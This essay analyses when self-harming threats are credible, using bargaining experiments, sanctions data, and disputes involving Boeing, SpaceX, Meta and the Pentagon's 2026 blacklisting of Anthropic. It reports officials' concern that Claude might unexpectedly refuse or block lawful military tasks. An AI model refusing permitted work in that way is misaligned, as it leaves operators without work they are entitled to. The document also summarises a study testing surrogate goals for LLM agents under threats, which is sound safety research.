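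Ministries and companies also make decisions in groups. Economists have had teams play the ultimatum game, but when a team rejects an offer, its members lose all the money they would have shared. Officials who reject a deal on behalf of a ministry may not bear the whole loss themselves. Laboratory rejection rates may therefore understate how readily an official would punish, even though the stakes for the government are far larger.

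### Leaving for another partner

A responder in the basic game has no outside option. In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, bargainers did have one, and the outside option principle predicted the results well. This suggests that people can tell when a threat to leave is empty.

Later evidence is less favorable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and pairs often wasted part of what they could have shared. A lab shouldn't assume that a government with no good substitute will make modest demands.

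The timing of exit affects bargaining outcomes. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared a "bazaar", in which only the player who receives an offer can leave, with a "high-tech market", in which the proposer can also leave as soon as the other side refuses. Theory predicts that proposers get much more in the high-tech market, because the other side cannot gain by threatening delay. The results matched this prediction once Sloof allowed for a sizable group of players who disliked unequal outcomes.

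Competition changes behavior much more than a single alternative does. When two or more proposers bid for one responder, the responder gets almost the whole sum, and the losing proposers get nothing. Slonim and Roth ran a similar market alongside their ultimatum games, and the price quickly reached the competitive level at all three stakes. A government with several good suppliers could therefore expect excellent terms without threatening anyone, unless all the suppliers refused the same uses on principle.

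### Fighting for a reputation

In the chain-store game, fighting one competitor can deter the next, whereas rejecting a stranger's offer doesn't improve the responder's later offers. In a 1994 laboratory experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin, a player acting as the monopolist faced a series of possible entrants, who knew that a minority of monopolists earned more by fighting than by sharing the market. The other monopolists lost money on every fight, but they still often fought early entrants. They gave way more often near the end of the series, as Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts.

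The experiment supports the idea that people will accept losses to build a reputation. But its entrants all faced the same decision and knew what a fight might mean, whereas a rival lab may be unsure why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

Some people will even give up money to build a reputation for a whole group. In a variant that Güth and Kocher describe, responders answer without knowing what the proposer offered, so they can't punish a particular unfair offer. A few still refused. They seem to have done so mainly because they thought responders should punish now and then to keep proposers from taking more and more. This resembles a policy of refusal, and a lab could likewise refuse a demand partly to benefit other labs.

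A public threat puts a different kind of reputation at risk. Fearon's theory of audience costs assumes that people punish leaders who threaten and then back down. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested this by giving American adults a story about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version the president stays out of the conflict, and in another he threatens to send troops but never does. More people disapproved of the president who made the threat, although the United States stayed out in both versions.

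That comparison mixes two possible faults, since the second president both made a threat and failed to keep it. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger added a president who makes the threat and sends troops. Comparing this president with the one who backs down measures disapproval of inconsistency, while comparing him with the one who stays out measures disapproval of belligerence, along with opinions of the war itself. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two kinds of disapproval varies considerably with a leader's constituency.

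This distinction affects whether a threat is credible, because once an official has made a threat, only disapproval of inconsistency gives him a reason to carry it out. In the supplier game, a public ultimatum made the threat credible by cutting the value of backing down by 45, to 35, below the 40 that dropping the lab was worth. Suppose half of that 45 is disapproval of having made the threat. The official then loses 22.5 whatever he does next, so dropping the lab is worth only 17.5. Backing down is still worth 35, so he should back down.

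The answer depends on the official's audience. Supporters who like a fight, for example, will punish him mainly for retreating. Hegseth's most important audience may have been the president, whose reactions can't be measured by surveying the public.

### Giving threats a harmless target

All these experiments study the person who might punish. A proposal from research on AI agents would instead give the target a surrogate goal, an additional aim that serves as a decoy, so that a threat does less damage if someone carries it out.

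Suppose an AI agent handles business for David, who owns a restaurant. A fraudulent company tells the agent that it will spend $100 spreading rumors about David unless he buys a place in its directory. David has already instructed the agent to care as much about the company burning $100 of its own money as about it spending $100 on rumors. The company can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way and at the same cost if it carries out the threat. But if the agent refuses and the company burns the money, David loses nothing.

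Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, this arrangement leaves the threatener no worse off. The threatener must believe that the agent cares about the decoy, and must have some reason to choose the decoy over the ordinary threat. David could provide that reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the ordinary threat.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse. To estimate how often the models gave in, they sampled 20 answers per scenario.

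In early trials of the models' ordinary reactions to threats, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before they could test anything else.

They then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, of GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios, followed by a test on the other 32. The third split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money. In the second, it translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and in the third it answers the translated threat. The third conversation doesn't include the original threat, so the model can't reason that burning money would hurt nobody. The fourth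 method added training specifically for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary reactions best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked this with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so an agent with a good surrogate goal should behave normally. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the model did not reason before answering. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well follow a simple prompt better.

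The experiment tested only the target's responses, with no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it can't show that real threateners would aim at the decoy. A lab could give a surrogate goal to an AI agent that negotiates on its behalf, but it would find it much harder to adopt one itself. Few officials would believe that a company's staff and investors dreaded a harmless waste of government money as much as a supply chain risk designation. An official who wants to look tough to other suppliers might accept a decoy, since carrying out the threat would still show that he was willing to bear a cost, but one who wants the lab to suffer would not.

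## The record of sanctions and earlier disputes with indispensable suppliers

Governments seldom threaten to drop a supplier they can't easily replace, but they often threaten other countries with economic sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them. Its exporters lose customers, and its importers have to buy elsewhere. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) cites an estimate that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports. Firms bear most of that loss, and the officials who choose sanctions bear very little. A responder who rejects an offer in an ultimatum game gives up her own money, so in this respect sanctions are a closer comparison to a dispute with a lab.

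### How often sanctions threats work

The most useful record is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policy. Researchers call the country that makes the threat the sender, and the United States was the main sender in 48 percent of the cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

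The researchers searched newspapers and news digests for possible cases, then summarized and coded each one. They counted an official's statement, a draft bill or a conditional law as a threat, even if it was vague, as long as it named the offending behavior and raised the possibility of sanctions. If they found no mention of the sanctions for a year, they treated the case as over. They also judged whether sanctions would cost each side little, a good deal or a great deal. Every target counts as a separate case, so a single US campaign to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court accounts for 71 cases.

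The target gave way at least partly in 384 of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome (37.5 percent). Counting negotiated settlements as successes, though the sender usually concedes something in them too, raises the total to 576 (56 percent). Of those 576 successes, 262 came before the sender imposed sanctions and 314 came afterwards. A target that refuses at first may therefore still give way after sanctions begin.

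*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) covers 625 threats whose expected costs are recorded in the dataset. It counts only full or partial concessions as successes.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The target gave way to the threat | 134 |
| The target did not give way, and the sender imposed nothing | 206 |
| The sender imposed sanctions, and the target then gave way | 93 |
| The sender imposed sanctions, and the target still did not give way | 192 |

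Senders thus carried out their threats against 58 percent of the targets that did not give way (285 of 491). A lab could use this as a first estimate of its chance of being punished for refusing, but the figure needs adjusting. The 206 cases without sanctions include negotiated settlements as well as abandoned threats, and many of the threats were much vaguer than an ultimatum with a deadline. Both facts suggest a higher risk for a lab that flatly refuses an explicit demand. But a tariff on a small country hurts the United States far less than losing its only supplier of something important would, which suggests a lower risk.

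### Does the sender's own cost matter?

The supplier game implies that targets should resist more often when sanctions would hurt the sender. Morgan and Kobayashi found weak support for this. In their simplest statistical model of disputes outside international security, about 23 percent of threats succeed if the sanctions would cost the sender little, and only 8 percent if they would cost it a good deal. When they controlled for trade, alliances, systems of government and the clarity of the demand, the estimated effect shrank by only about a tenth but was no longer distinguishable from zero. Missing data had cut the sample for this analysis to 434 cases, so a real effect would have been harder to detect.

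Their result on carrying out threats is more surprising. They tested an earlier model by Morgan and Anne Miers, in which the sender does not know whether the target is weak or tough. A weak target sometimes resists, hoping the sender will think it is tough and back down. Few weak targets dare to do this if the sanctions would be devastating, so a target that resists anyway is probably tough, and the sender has little reason to impose them. The model therefore predicts that senders will carry out their most damaging threats less often.

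Outside disputes that were especially important to the target, senders carried out about 55 percent of threats of sanctions that would do the target little damage and about 66 percent of threats of more damaging ones. The difference became clearer with the additional controls. Responders in the ultimatum game also seem to care how much damage they do for each unit they give up. Another possible explanation for the sanctions result is that a sender that already means to act may choose a harsher measure to threaten. Either way, the severity of a threatened designation is no reason for a lab to doubt that the government will carry it out.

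Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that senders and targets of sanctions pay much less attention to each other than bargaining theory assumes. That conclusion may be too strong, because they measured costs in two broad categories and inferred how much each side cared from the subject of the dispute. Even a sound theory could fail a test with measures this crude. They also did not test whether senders hold back when sanctions would hurt the senders themselves, which is what a supplier would most like to know.

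Their alternative explanation is still worth considering. A government imposes sanctions by passing a rule, and firms adjust by finding new customers, changing their business or evading the rule. If sanctions stop $3 million of trade a year, most of the loss comes early, while firms adjust, rather than recurring at $3 million every year until the sanctions end. Going back to the old partners later would mean adjusting again. A target might therefore prefer conceding to suffering any sanctions, yet prefer to hold out once they have begun, because it has already paid most of the cost. It might still resist at first if it doubted that the sender would enforce its rule.

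Switching AI suppliers causes a similar pattern of losses. Once a government has retrained its staff on a rival's model, returning to the lab would mean switching again, and the lab may have replaced the lost revenue. The threat is much weaker once the government has carried it out, because the lab then gains much less by conceding. The government's losses are also largest at the start, which may encourage an official to go ahead if he thinks he can get through six difficult months. The comparison fails if the rival's model stays worse, because the losses then continue after everyone has adjusted.

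### Why successful threats are hard to find

A list of imposed sanctions consists mostly of hard cases, in which the target did not believe the threat or did not care enough about the harm. A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start, and both governments may prefer to keep the episode quiet. For many years, scholars thought that sanctions rarely worked, but they relied largely on cases in which sanctions had been imposed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the standard list before the newer dataset, put the success rate between 1900 and 1990 at 34 percent. Only five of their 116 cases had ended at the threat stage.

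Drezner looked for the missing successful threats in American disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental rules. The law requires officials to announce threats in these areas through a formal process, so even the threats that worked left a record. He counted a threat as successful only if the other country made significant concessions and put them into effect.

| Subject of dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
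|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labor standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference for trade barriers could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. The 67 percent figure overstates the chance that a threat works, because when a threat failed and the United States went ahead, the episode moved to the right-hand column. Of all 195 threats, 90 (46 percent) succeeded before the United States acted. The United States then punished 60 (57 percent) of the 105 targets that had not made significant concessions. This is almost the same rate as Morgan and Kobayashi found in a much wider range of disputes.

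The right-hand column also contains many successes. In environmental disputes, several countries changed their behavior within days of being sanctioned, apparently because they had thought the threat was a bluff. A government that expects the other side to give in this quickly may be willing to carry out a self-harming threat for a short time.

Selection can distort the record at earlier stages too. Some targets comply before anyone threatens them, and some senders keep quiet because they expect a threat to fail. If a lab drops a restriction after a hint from an official, the public will probably never hear about the threat. Someone who studied only the suppliers that governments have dropped might conclude that these threats never work.

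Drezner's earlier paper *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) helps explain why senders impose sanctions that are likely to fail. He argued that a sender that expects many future disputes with its target is more willing to accept the harm sanctions do to it, while a target that expects them is less willing to concede, because each concession weakens its position in the next dispute. If the demand also can't be divided, the two sides can end up in a long and damaging deadlock. Red lines are hard to divide, and a government that will be buying AI for decades can expect many more disputes with labs.

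### The price of an empty threat

Some of the 206 cases without sanctions ended in settlements, but governments still back down so often that it is hard to believe doing so ruins them.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reached a similar conclusion about military crises. They found hardly any sign that leaders since 1945 had feared audience costs, the political price of failing to carry out a public threat. Leaders usually avoid the problem by warning of grave consequences without saying what or when. Later they can argue that the opponent did something slightly different from what they had warned against, or that a minor measure fulfilled the threat. The public also cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for an empty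 threat.

They found some audience costs where the public had been hawkish from the start, but these are hard to separate from the political penalty for defying hawkish voters. By contrast, Walentek and colleagues (2021), in *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, found that threats become more effective relative to imposed sanctions as domestic audience costs rise. But they measured these costs by how democratic a country is, and democracies differ from other countries in many ways that could affect their threats.

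If Snyder and Borghard are right, a lab has less reason to worry that a bluffing official will trap himself. In the earlier example, the lab's chance of being dropped after a public ultimatum would be 51 percent instead of 76. But the ultimatum would still be a bad sign. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

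### Boeing's suspension

Sanctions target foreigners, and the government imposing them can often do without the trade. The US Air Force had to be more careful in 2003, when it punished one of the two companies that built its new generation of large rockets.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin had competed for the launches in 1998, and Boeing ended up with 19 to Lockheed's seven. The Air Force later found that Boeing had held about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's confidential documents at the time, enough to reveal a good deal about Lockheed's costs and prices. According to *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* (Ray, 2003), Boeing took about four years to hand them all over.

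In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts, moved seven of their launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from another three. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported an estimate that the penalties could cost Boeing $1 billion. Peter Teets, the under secretary of the Air Force, said he hoped that "all contractors will take note", according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003).

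The Air Force limited how much the suspension hurt its own operations. It left Boeing 12 of its existing launches and made exceptions when it needed more from the company. The first was a $56.7 million contract extension that let Boeing keep launching GPS satellites, Furniss reported in FlightGlobal. The second, at the end of September, was for a spy satellite that had to launch from the West Coast. Lockheed had no launch pad there, and the Air Force said it had no choice, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003).

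That gap was partly the government's own doing. Lockheed had decided against building a California pad, and Boeing's contract then gave Boeing the only West Coast launch capability. When the Air Force announced the suspension, it also ended Boeing's exclusive position and let Lockheed convert an existing pad at Lockheed's own expense, an estimated $200 million. The Air Force would then lease launch services from Lockheed. So the government began preparing a substitute while punishing the supplier, and needed the waiver because the substitute wasn't ready.

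Officials meant Boeing's suspension to last 60 to 90 days, but it lasted 20 months, the longest ever for a major US defense contractor, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. It still ended before the Air Force placed its next large order, for 18 to 24 launches, which it expected to award in 2006. To have the suspension lifted, Boeing had to accept an outside compliance officer and pay its own costs from the affair, as Jablonski reports in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Teets said the country needed two launch systems.

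The Air Force suspended Boeing to punish past misconduct, not because Boeing had refused a demand, so the suspension wasn't strictly a self-harming threat. But it shows that being hard to replace may give a supplier little protection. Boeing kept the work that only it could do and lost launches that Lockheed could also fly. A government could treat a lab the same way, keeping its model on the few systems that depend on it and cancelling everything else. The government could credibly threaten to drop the lab wherever a rival was good enough, even though a threat to drop it completely would be hard to believe.

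In 2005 the Air Force adopted a new strategy to keep both companies in the launch business. The companies then decided to combine their launch work in a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance, so the Air Force no longer had two competing suppliers. Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed these changes partly to a commercial launch market that had not grown as expected, so the suspension was probably not the main cause.

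### SpaceX and the Dragon spacecraft

By 2025 the US government depended on SpaceX more than on any other space company. Its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing had built an alternative, Starliner, but after technical problems in 2024 NASA brought it back to Earth without its crew.

On June 5, 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, were publicly quarreling over a budget bill. Trump wrote on social media that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. That evening another user advised both men to cool off for a couple of days. Musk agreed and wrote that SpaceX would not decommission Dragon.

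Carrying out either threat would have hurt the man who made it. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to carry its astronauts, and SpaceX would have lost a profitable contract and given its largest customers a reason never to depend on it again. Trump's message also contained no clear demand that Musk could have met to end the danger. Both messages look more like anger than bargaining, which may be why Musk withdrew his so easily.

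The administration looked into carrying out Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. They worked out how much the cancellations would hurt the government only after Trump had made the threat. A lab that receives such a threat has some reason to wait, because the government may not yet have consulted the people who know how much it relies on the lab's product.

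Musk's threat lasted only a few hours, but the Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials were soon urging SpaceX's competitors to speed up work on their rockets and spacecraft. When a supplier reminds its customer how much damage it could do, the customer sees more reason to invest in a substitute.

### Companies that threaten to leave

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of leaving Europe over the AI Act, but he took it back within two days. Meta went further in two disputes over laws meant to make large platforms pay news publishers.

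In February 2021 Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia. It also blocked the pages of some health and emergency services, apparently by mistake. Within a week the government agreed to amend its bill, and Meta restored the news. The amendment required the government to consider a platform's voluntary deals with publishers before applying the law to that platform. Meta signed several such deals but announced in 2024 that it would not renew them.

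Neither Meta nor the Canadian government gave way over the Online News Act. After Parliament passed the Act, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, and the block was still in place two years later. The federal government had responded to Meta's plans by suspending its own advertising on both platforms. Google instead agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year in return for an exemption.

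Meta probably lost very little. It said that news made up less than 3 percent of what Canadians saw in their Facebook feeds, and the law did not apply to a platform that carried no news. If blocking news was cheaper for Meta than paying for it, the company was giving a warning rather than making a self-harming threat, and Canada should have believed it. Publishers suffered much more. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that they lost about 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

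### Comparing the disputes

| Episode | What the threatener could use instead | Ease of reversing the step | Who would lose, or lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and Boeing, 2003 | Lockheed, for most launches | Fairly easy | Mainly Boeing | Carried out, with waivers |
| Trump and SpaceX's contracts, 2025 | Nothing comparable for crew flights | Difficult | NASA, the Pentagon and SpaceX | Not carried out |
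| Musk and Dragon, 2025 | No customer like NASA | Difficult | NASA and SpaceX | Withdrawn the same day |
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | No market like Europe | Possible, after losing users to rivals | OpenAI and its European users | Withdrawn in two days |
| Meta and Australia, 2021 | Other content | Easy | Mainly publishers and readers | Carried out for about a week |
| Meta and Canada, 2023 | Other content | Easy | Mainly publishers and readers | Carried out for at least two years |

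The three parties that carried out their threats had tolerable substitutes, could reverse their actions, and left most of the damage to others. The other three backed down when they had no good substitute and would have suffered badly themselves. Backward induction predicts this pattern, which makes the Pentagon's later decision to drop Claude look unusual. Publicity doesn't distinguish the two groups, because all six episodes were public. Musk and Altman retreated in front of a large audience and seem to have suffered little for it, which fits Snyder and Borghard's view better than Fearon's.

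Substitutes, reversibility and the distribution of losses vary together in these cases, so the comparison can't show which of them matters most. None of the six involves a government that had a poor substitute and officials who felt none of the loss, which would be a much better test.

There are also far too few cases to estimate how often such threats are bluffs. Even if people carried out 63 percent of such threats, all three in a random sample of three would be abandoned about one time in twenty. The three abandoned threats here are not a random sample, since two came from the same quarrel on the same day and all three involved famous people whose threats made news.

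Cases in which a supplier quietly gave way are missing altogether. Procurement officials, unlike trade officials, don't have to announce their threats, and a company that has just accepted new terms under pressure has little reason to tell its other customers.

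## The Pentagon's threat to drop Claude and what followed

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in public, set a deadline and carried out the threat when the deadline passed. Few disputes between a government and a supplier leave such a full record, which in this case includes written predictions from before anyone knew the outcome.

### From contract to designation

Anthropic's models reached the military's classified networks in 2024. In July 2025 the company signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the government's version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the ordinary one, but the contract still prohibited using it to spy on Americans or to build weapons that kill without human oversight. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets.

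In January 2026 Hegseth said he would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and early that year the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. US forces used Claude that January in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its use in the raid. Axios reported that Amodei denied it when he met Hegseth.

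By mid-February, officials were talking openly about dropping Claude. One told Axios that everything was on the table, including ending the partnership, but that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Zvi quotes the official who promised to punish Anthropic as also saying that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", so the official evidently understood that carrying out the threat would hurt the Pentagon too.

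Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum on Tuesday, February 24, and Amodei refused in writing on Thursday. The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the deadline. He threatened only to end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and did not mention the Defense Production Act.

On Friday afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. That evening Hegseth announced the designation, writing that military contractors and suppliers could not "conduct any commercial activity" with the company and that "This decision is final", according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. The next day the United States struck Iran, and Quartz reported that the military's Middle East headquarters was still using Claude for targeting and intelligence.

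Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. The next day, the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026), and it allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems. The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic sued on March 9. A district judge ruled for the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

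### Why neither side gave way

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, explained its position in a podcast interview. The military blogger CDR Salamander published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Michael said that when he took over the AI portfolio, he found 25 pages of restrictions in the contract, including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and for defense against missile attacks. He argued that the military should decide how to use AI, just as it decides where to fly a plane it has bought from Boeing.

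Michael's most vivid example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves an operator two minutes to respond. He said that when he asked Anthropic what should happen then, the answer was to call the company. He acknowledged that Anthropic later denied saying this.

A restriction can hamper operations even if nobody invokes it, because commanders have to plan around it. CDR Salamander recalls this problem from serving with the NATO-led force in Kabul. A district might have 2,500 allied troops on paper, but most of their governments would not let them leave the base. It can also be unclear what a restriction covers. Michael asked Anthropic about software that picks out the decoys in a drone swarm and aims a laser at the real drones, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an autonomous weapon. A senior official told Axios that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate such cases one by one or accept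 Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them.

The Pentagon had only one model in its classified systems, so it had no substitute if this happened during an operation. If its account of the Palantir episode was right, the Pentagon also had some reason to think Anthropic might object to particular missions.

Most of these concerns, though serious, had little to do with what remained in dispute by late February. Anthropic was by then willing to loosen all its restrictions except the two red lines, according to Axios' *Hegseth to meet Anthropic CEO as Pentagon threatens banishment*. Shooting down a missile with an operator at the controls would cross neither line. As Zvi pointed out, Claude's training largely determines what it will do, so new contract terms would also do little to prevent an unexpected refusal during an operation. A second supplier, or a guarantee of continued service, would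 have protected the Pentagon better.

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore permit some of the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent. This was a good answer to officials who said that the red lines were unnecessary because the law already forbade such uses.

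He supported partly autonomous weapons and objected to fully autonomous ones mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wrote that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

Both sides' statements suggested that the red lines made little difference to current military work, so each could reasonably ask why the other would not give way. But both had other audiences to consider. Michael was also negotiating with three other AI developers, and Anthropic had staff and customers who had chosen it partly for its caution.

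### Testing the charge of contradiction

Hegseth proposed either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, but not both, so Amodei was wrong in one sense to call the two measures contradictory. Dean Ball, a former Trump official quoted by Zvi, objected more precisely that they rest on incompatible findings. Claude can't be both something the military must keep out of its supply chain and something so vital that the government must commandeer it, though it may be neither.

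The Pentagon could reply that a supplier is dangerous because the military depends on it. The only supplier of a model used for targeting, for example, could do a great deal of harm by withdrawing it. The government could remove this danger either by taking control of the supply or by finding another supplier, so a finding that the supplier is dangerous could support both measures.

This reply works only if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would restrict or withdraw its model. According to the Lawfare analysis that Zvi quotes, the statutes behind such designations are aimed at sabotage and subversion. A military that suspected sabotage is unlikely to have kept using Claude for weeks in a war. The Pentagon's behavior fits a fear of dependence much better. That fear would justify requiring a backup supplier, and perhaps replacing Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors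 from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth's alternatives were so different that they also suggested to Anthropic that he had chosen them mainly to pressure the company. Officials who had identified a particular danger would usually know which remedy it required.

### What observers expected

Before the deadline, Zvi quoted prediction markets that put the chance of compliance at 14 percent, designation at 16 percent and use of the Defense Production Act at 23 percent. Traders thus thought the Pentagon was more likely to compel Anthropic, and keep Claude, than to designate the company, which is consistent with the supplier game. Zvi thought the Pentagon was probably no longer considering designation.

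Anthropic refused, and the government designated it without using the Act. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. For these three prices it is

(0.14² + 0.84² + 0.23²)/3 ≈ 0.26.

Lower scores are better, and someone who had given each event a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25. The markets' poor score is very weak evidence about their accuracy. If the prices had been exactly right, designation would still have happened about one time in six. Compliance would have produced an equally bad score, so perfectly calibrated markets would do this badly about three times in ten.

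Or suppose a lab had put equal trust in the markets and in a pessimist who gave designation a 40 percent chance. After the designation, it should favor the pessimist by 5 to 2. It should therefore be more cautious next time, without dismissing the markets.

Observers also disagreed about which measure would do the least damage. Ball thought it obvious that the Pentagon should cancel the contract and hire one or more rival labs. He expected using the Defense Production Act to backfire in court, and thought a designation might threaten Anthropic's survival by frightening investors. Zvi agreed that cancellation was better, but expected most of the burden of a designation to fall on the Pentagon and its contractors. Understanding AI predicted that Hegseth would regret carrying out either threat, partly because companies with mostly private customers might rather stop working for the Pentagon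 than give up Claude.

The last prediction never had a proper test, because the formal letter was narrow enough that most companies did not have to choose between Claude and the Pentagon. Some defense technology companies dropped Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, as McNamee reported in Capital Brief. But Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on civilian projects, according to Heise's *After dispute*.

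Ball's case for cancellation looks strong in hindsight. The Pentagon had to replace Claude under either measure, and the designation also brought lawsuits and more work for contractors. Unlike cancellation alone, the designation gave the Pentagon a way to force Claude out of products that other companies supplied, such as Palantir's Maven. But the Pentagon was Palantir's customer and could presumably have asked for a different model.

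### What it cost the Pentagon

Before the ultimatum, Axios described removing Claude as "a massive task" and rival models as inferior. Removal was difficult partly because the military had built its own procedures around Claude. The Star's *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* (2026) notes that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Prompts that work well with one model often need to be changed and retested for another.

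The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude. On March 17 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

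On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. If he and Stanley were both right, Maven switched between mid-April and July. Hegseth's six-month deadline for the transition passed in late August, so the Pentagon was on course to finish about a month late.

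Michael's figure deserves some caution because he led the fight with Anthropic and had every reason to call the move a success. He also did not say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth of a migration may well include the hardest parts.

Dropping Claude overnight looked very damaging to the Pentagon itself, but carrying out the threat over seven months did much less harm. The military continued to use Claude in Maven while it waited for a replacement, so it did not have to fight without a model. Anthropic made this easier by promising to support the transition.

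The quality of the replacements is harder to judge. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than either. But users who compared a new ChatGPT with the Claude they had used earlier in the year were comparing it with an older model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June. Judging what the Pentagon gave up would require comparing its new models with the Claude it could have been using by September.

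Vincent also quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal for unclassified work, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. Those limits would slow down any model, so the time difference is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon would lose by dropping Claude.

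The cost of bringing in new suppliers should not all count as a cost of the threat, because the Pentagon would have spent some of it anyway. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer may change every month. The Pentagon later widened its choice of models, adding Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

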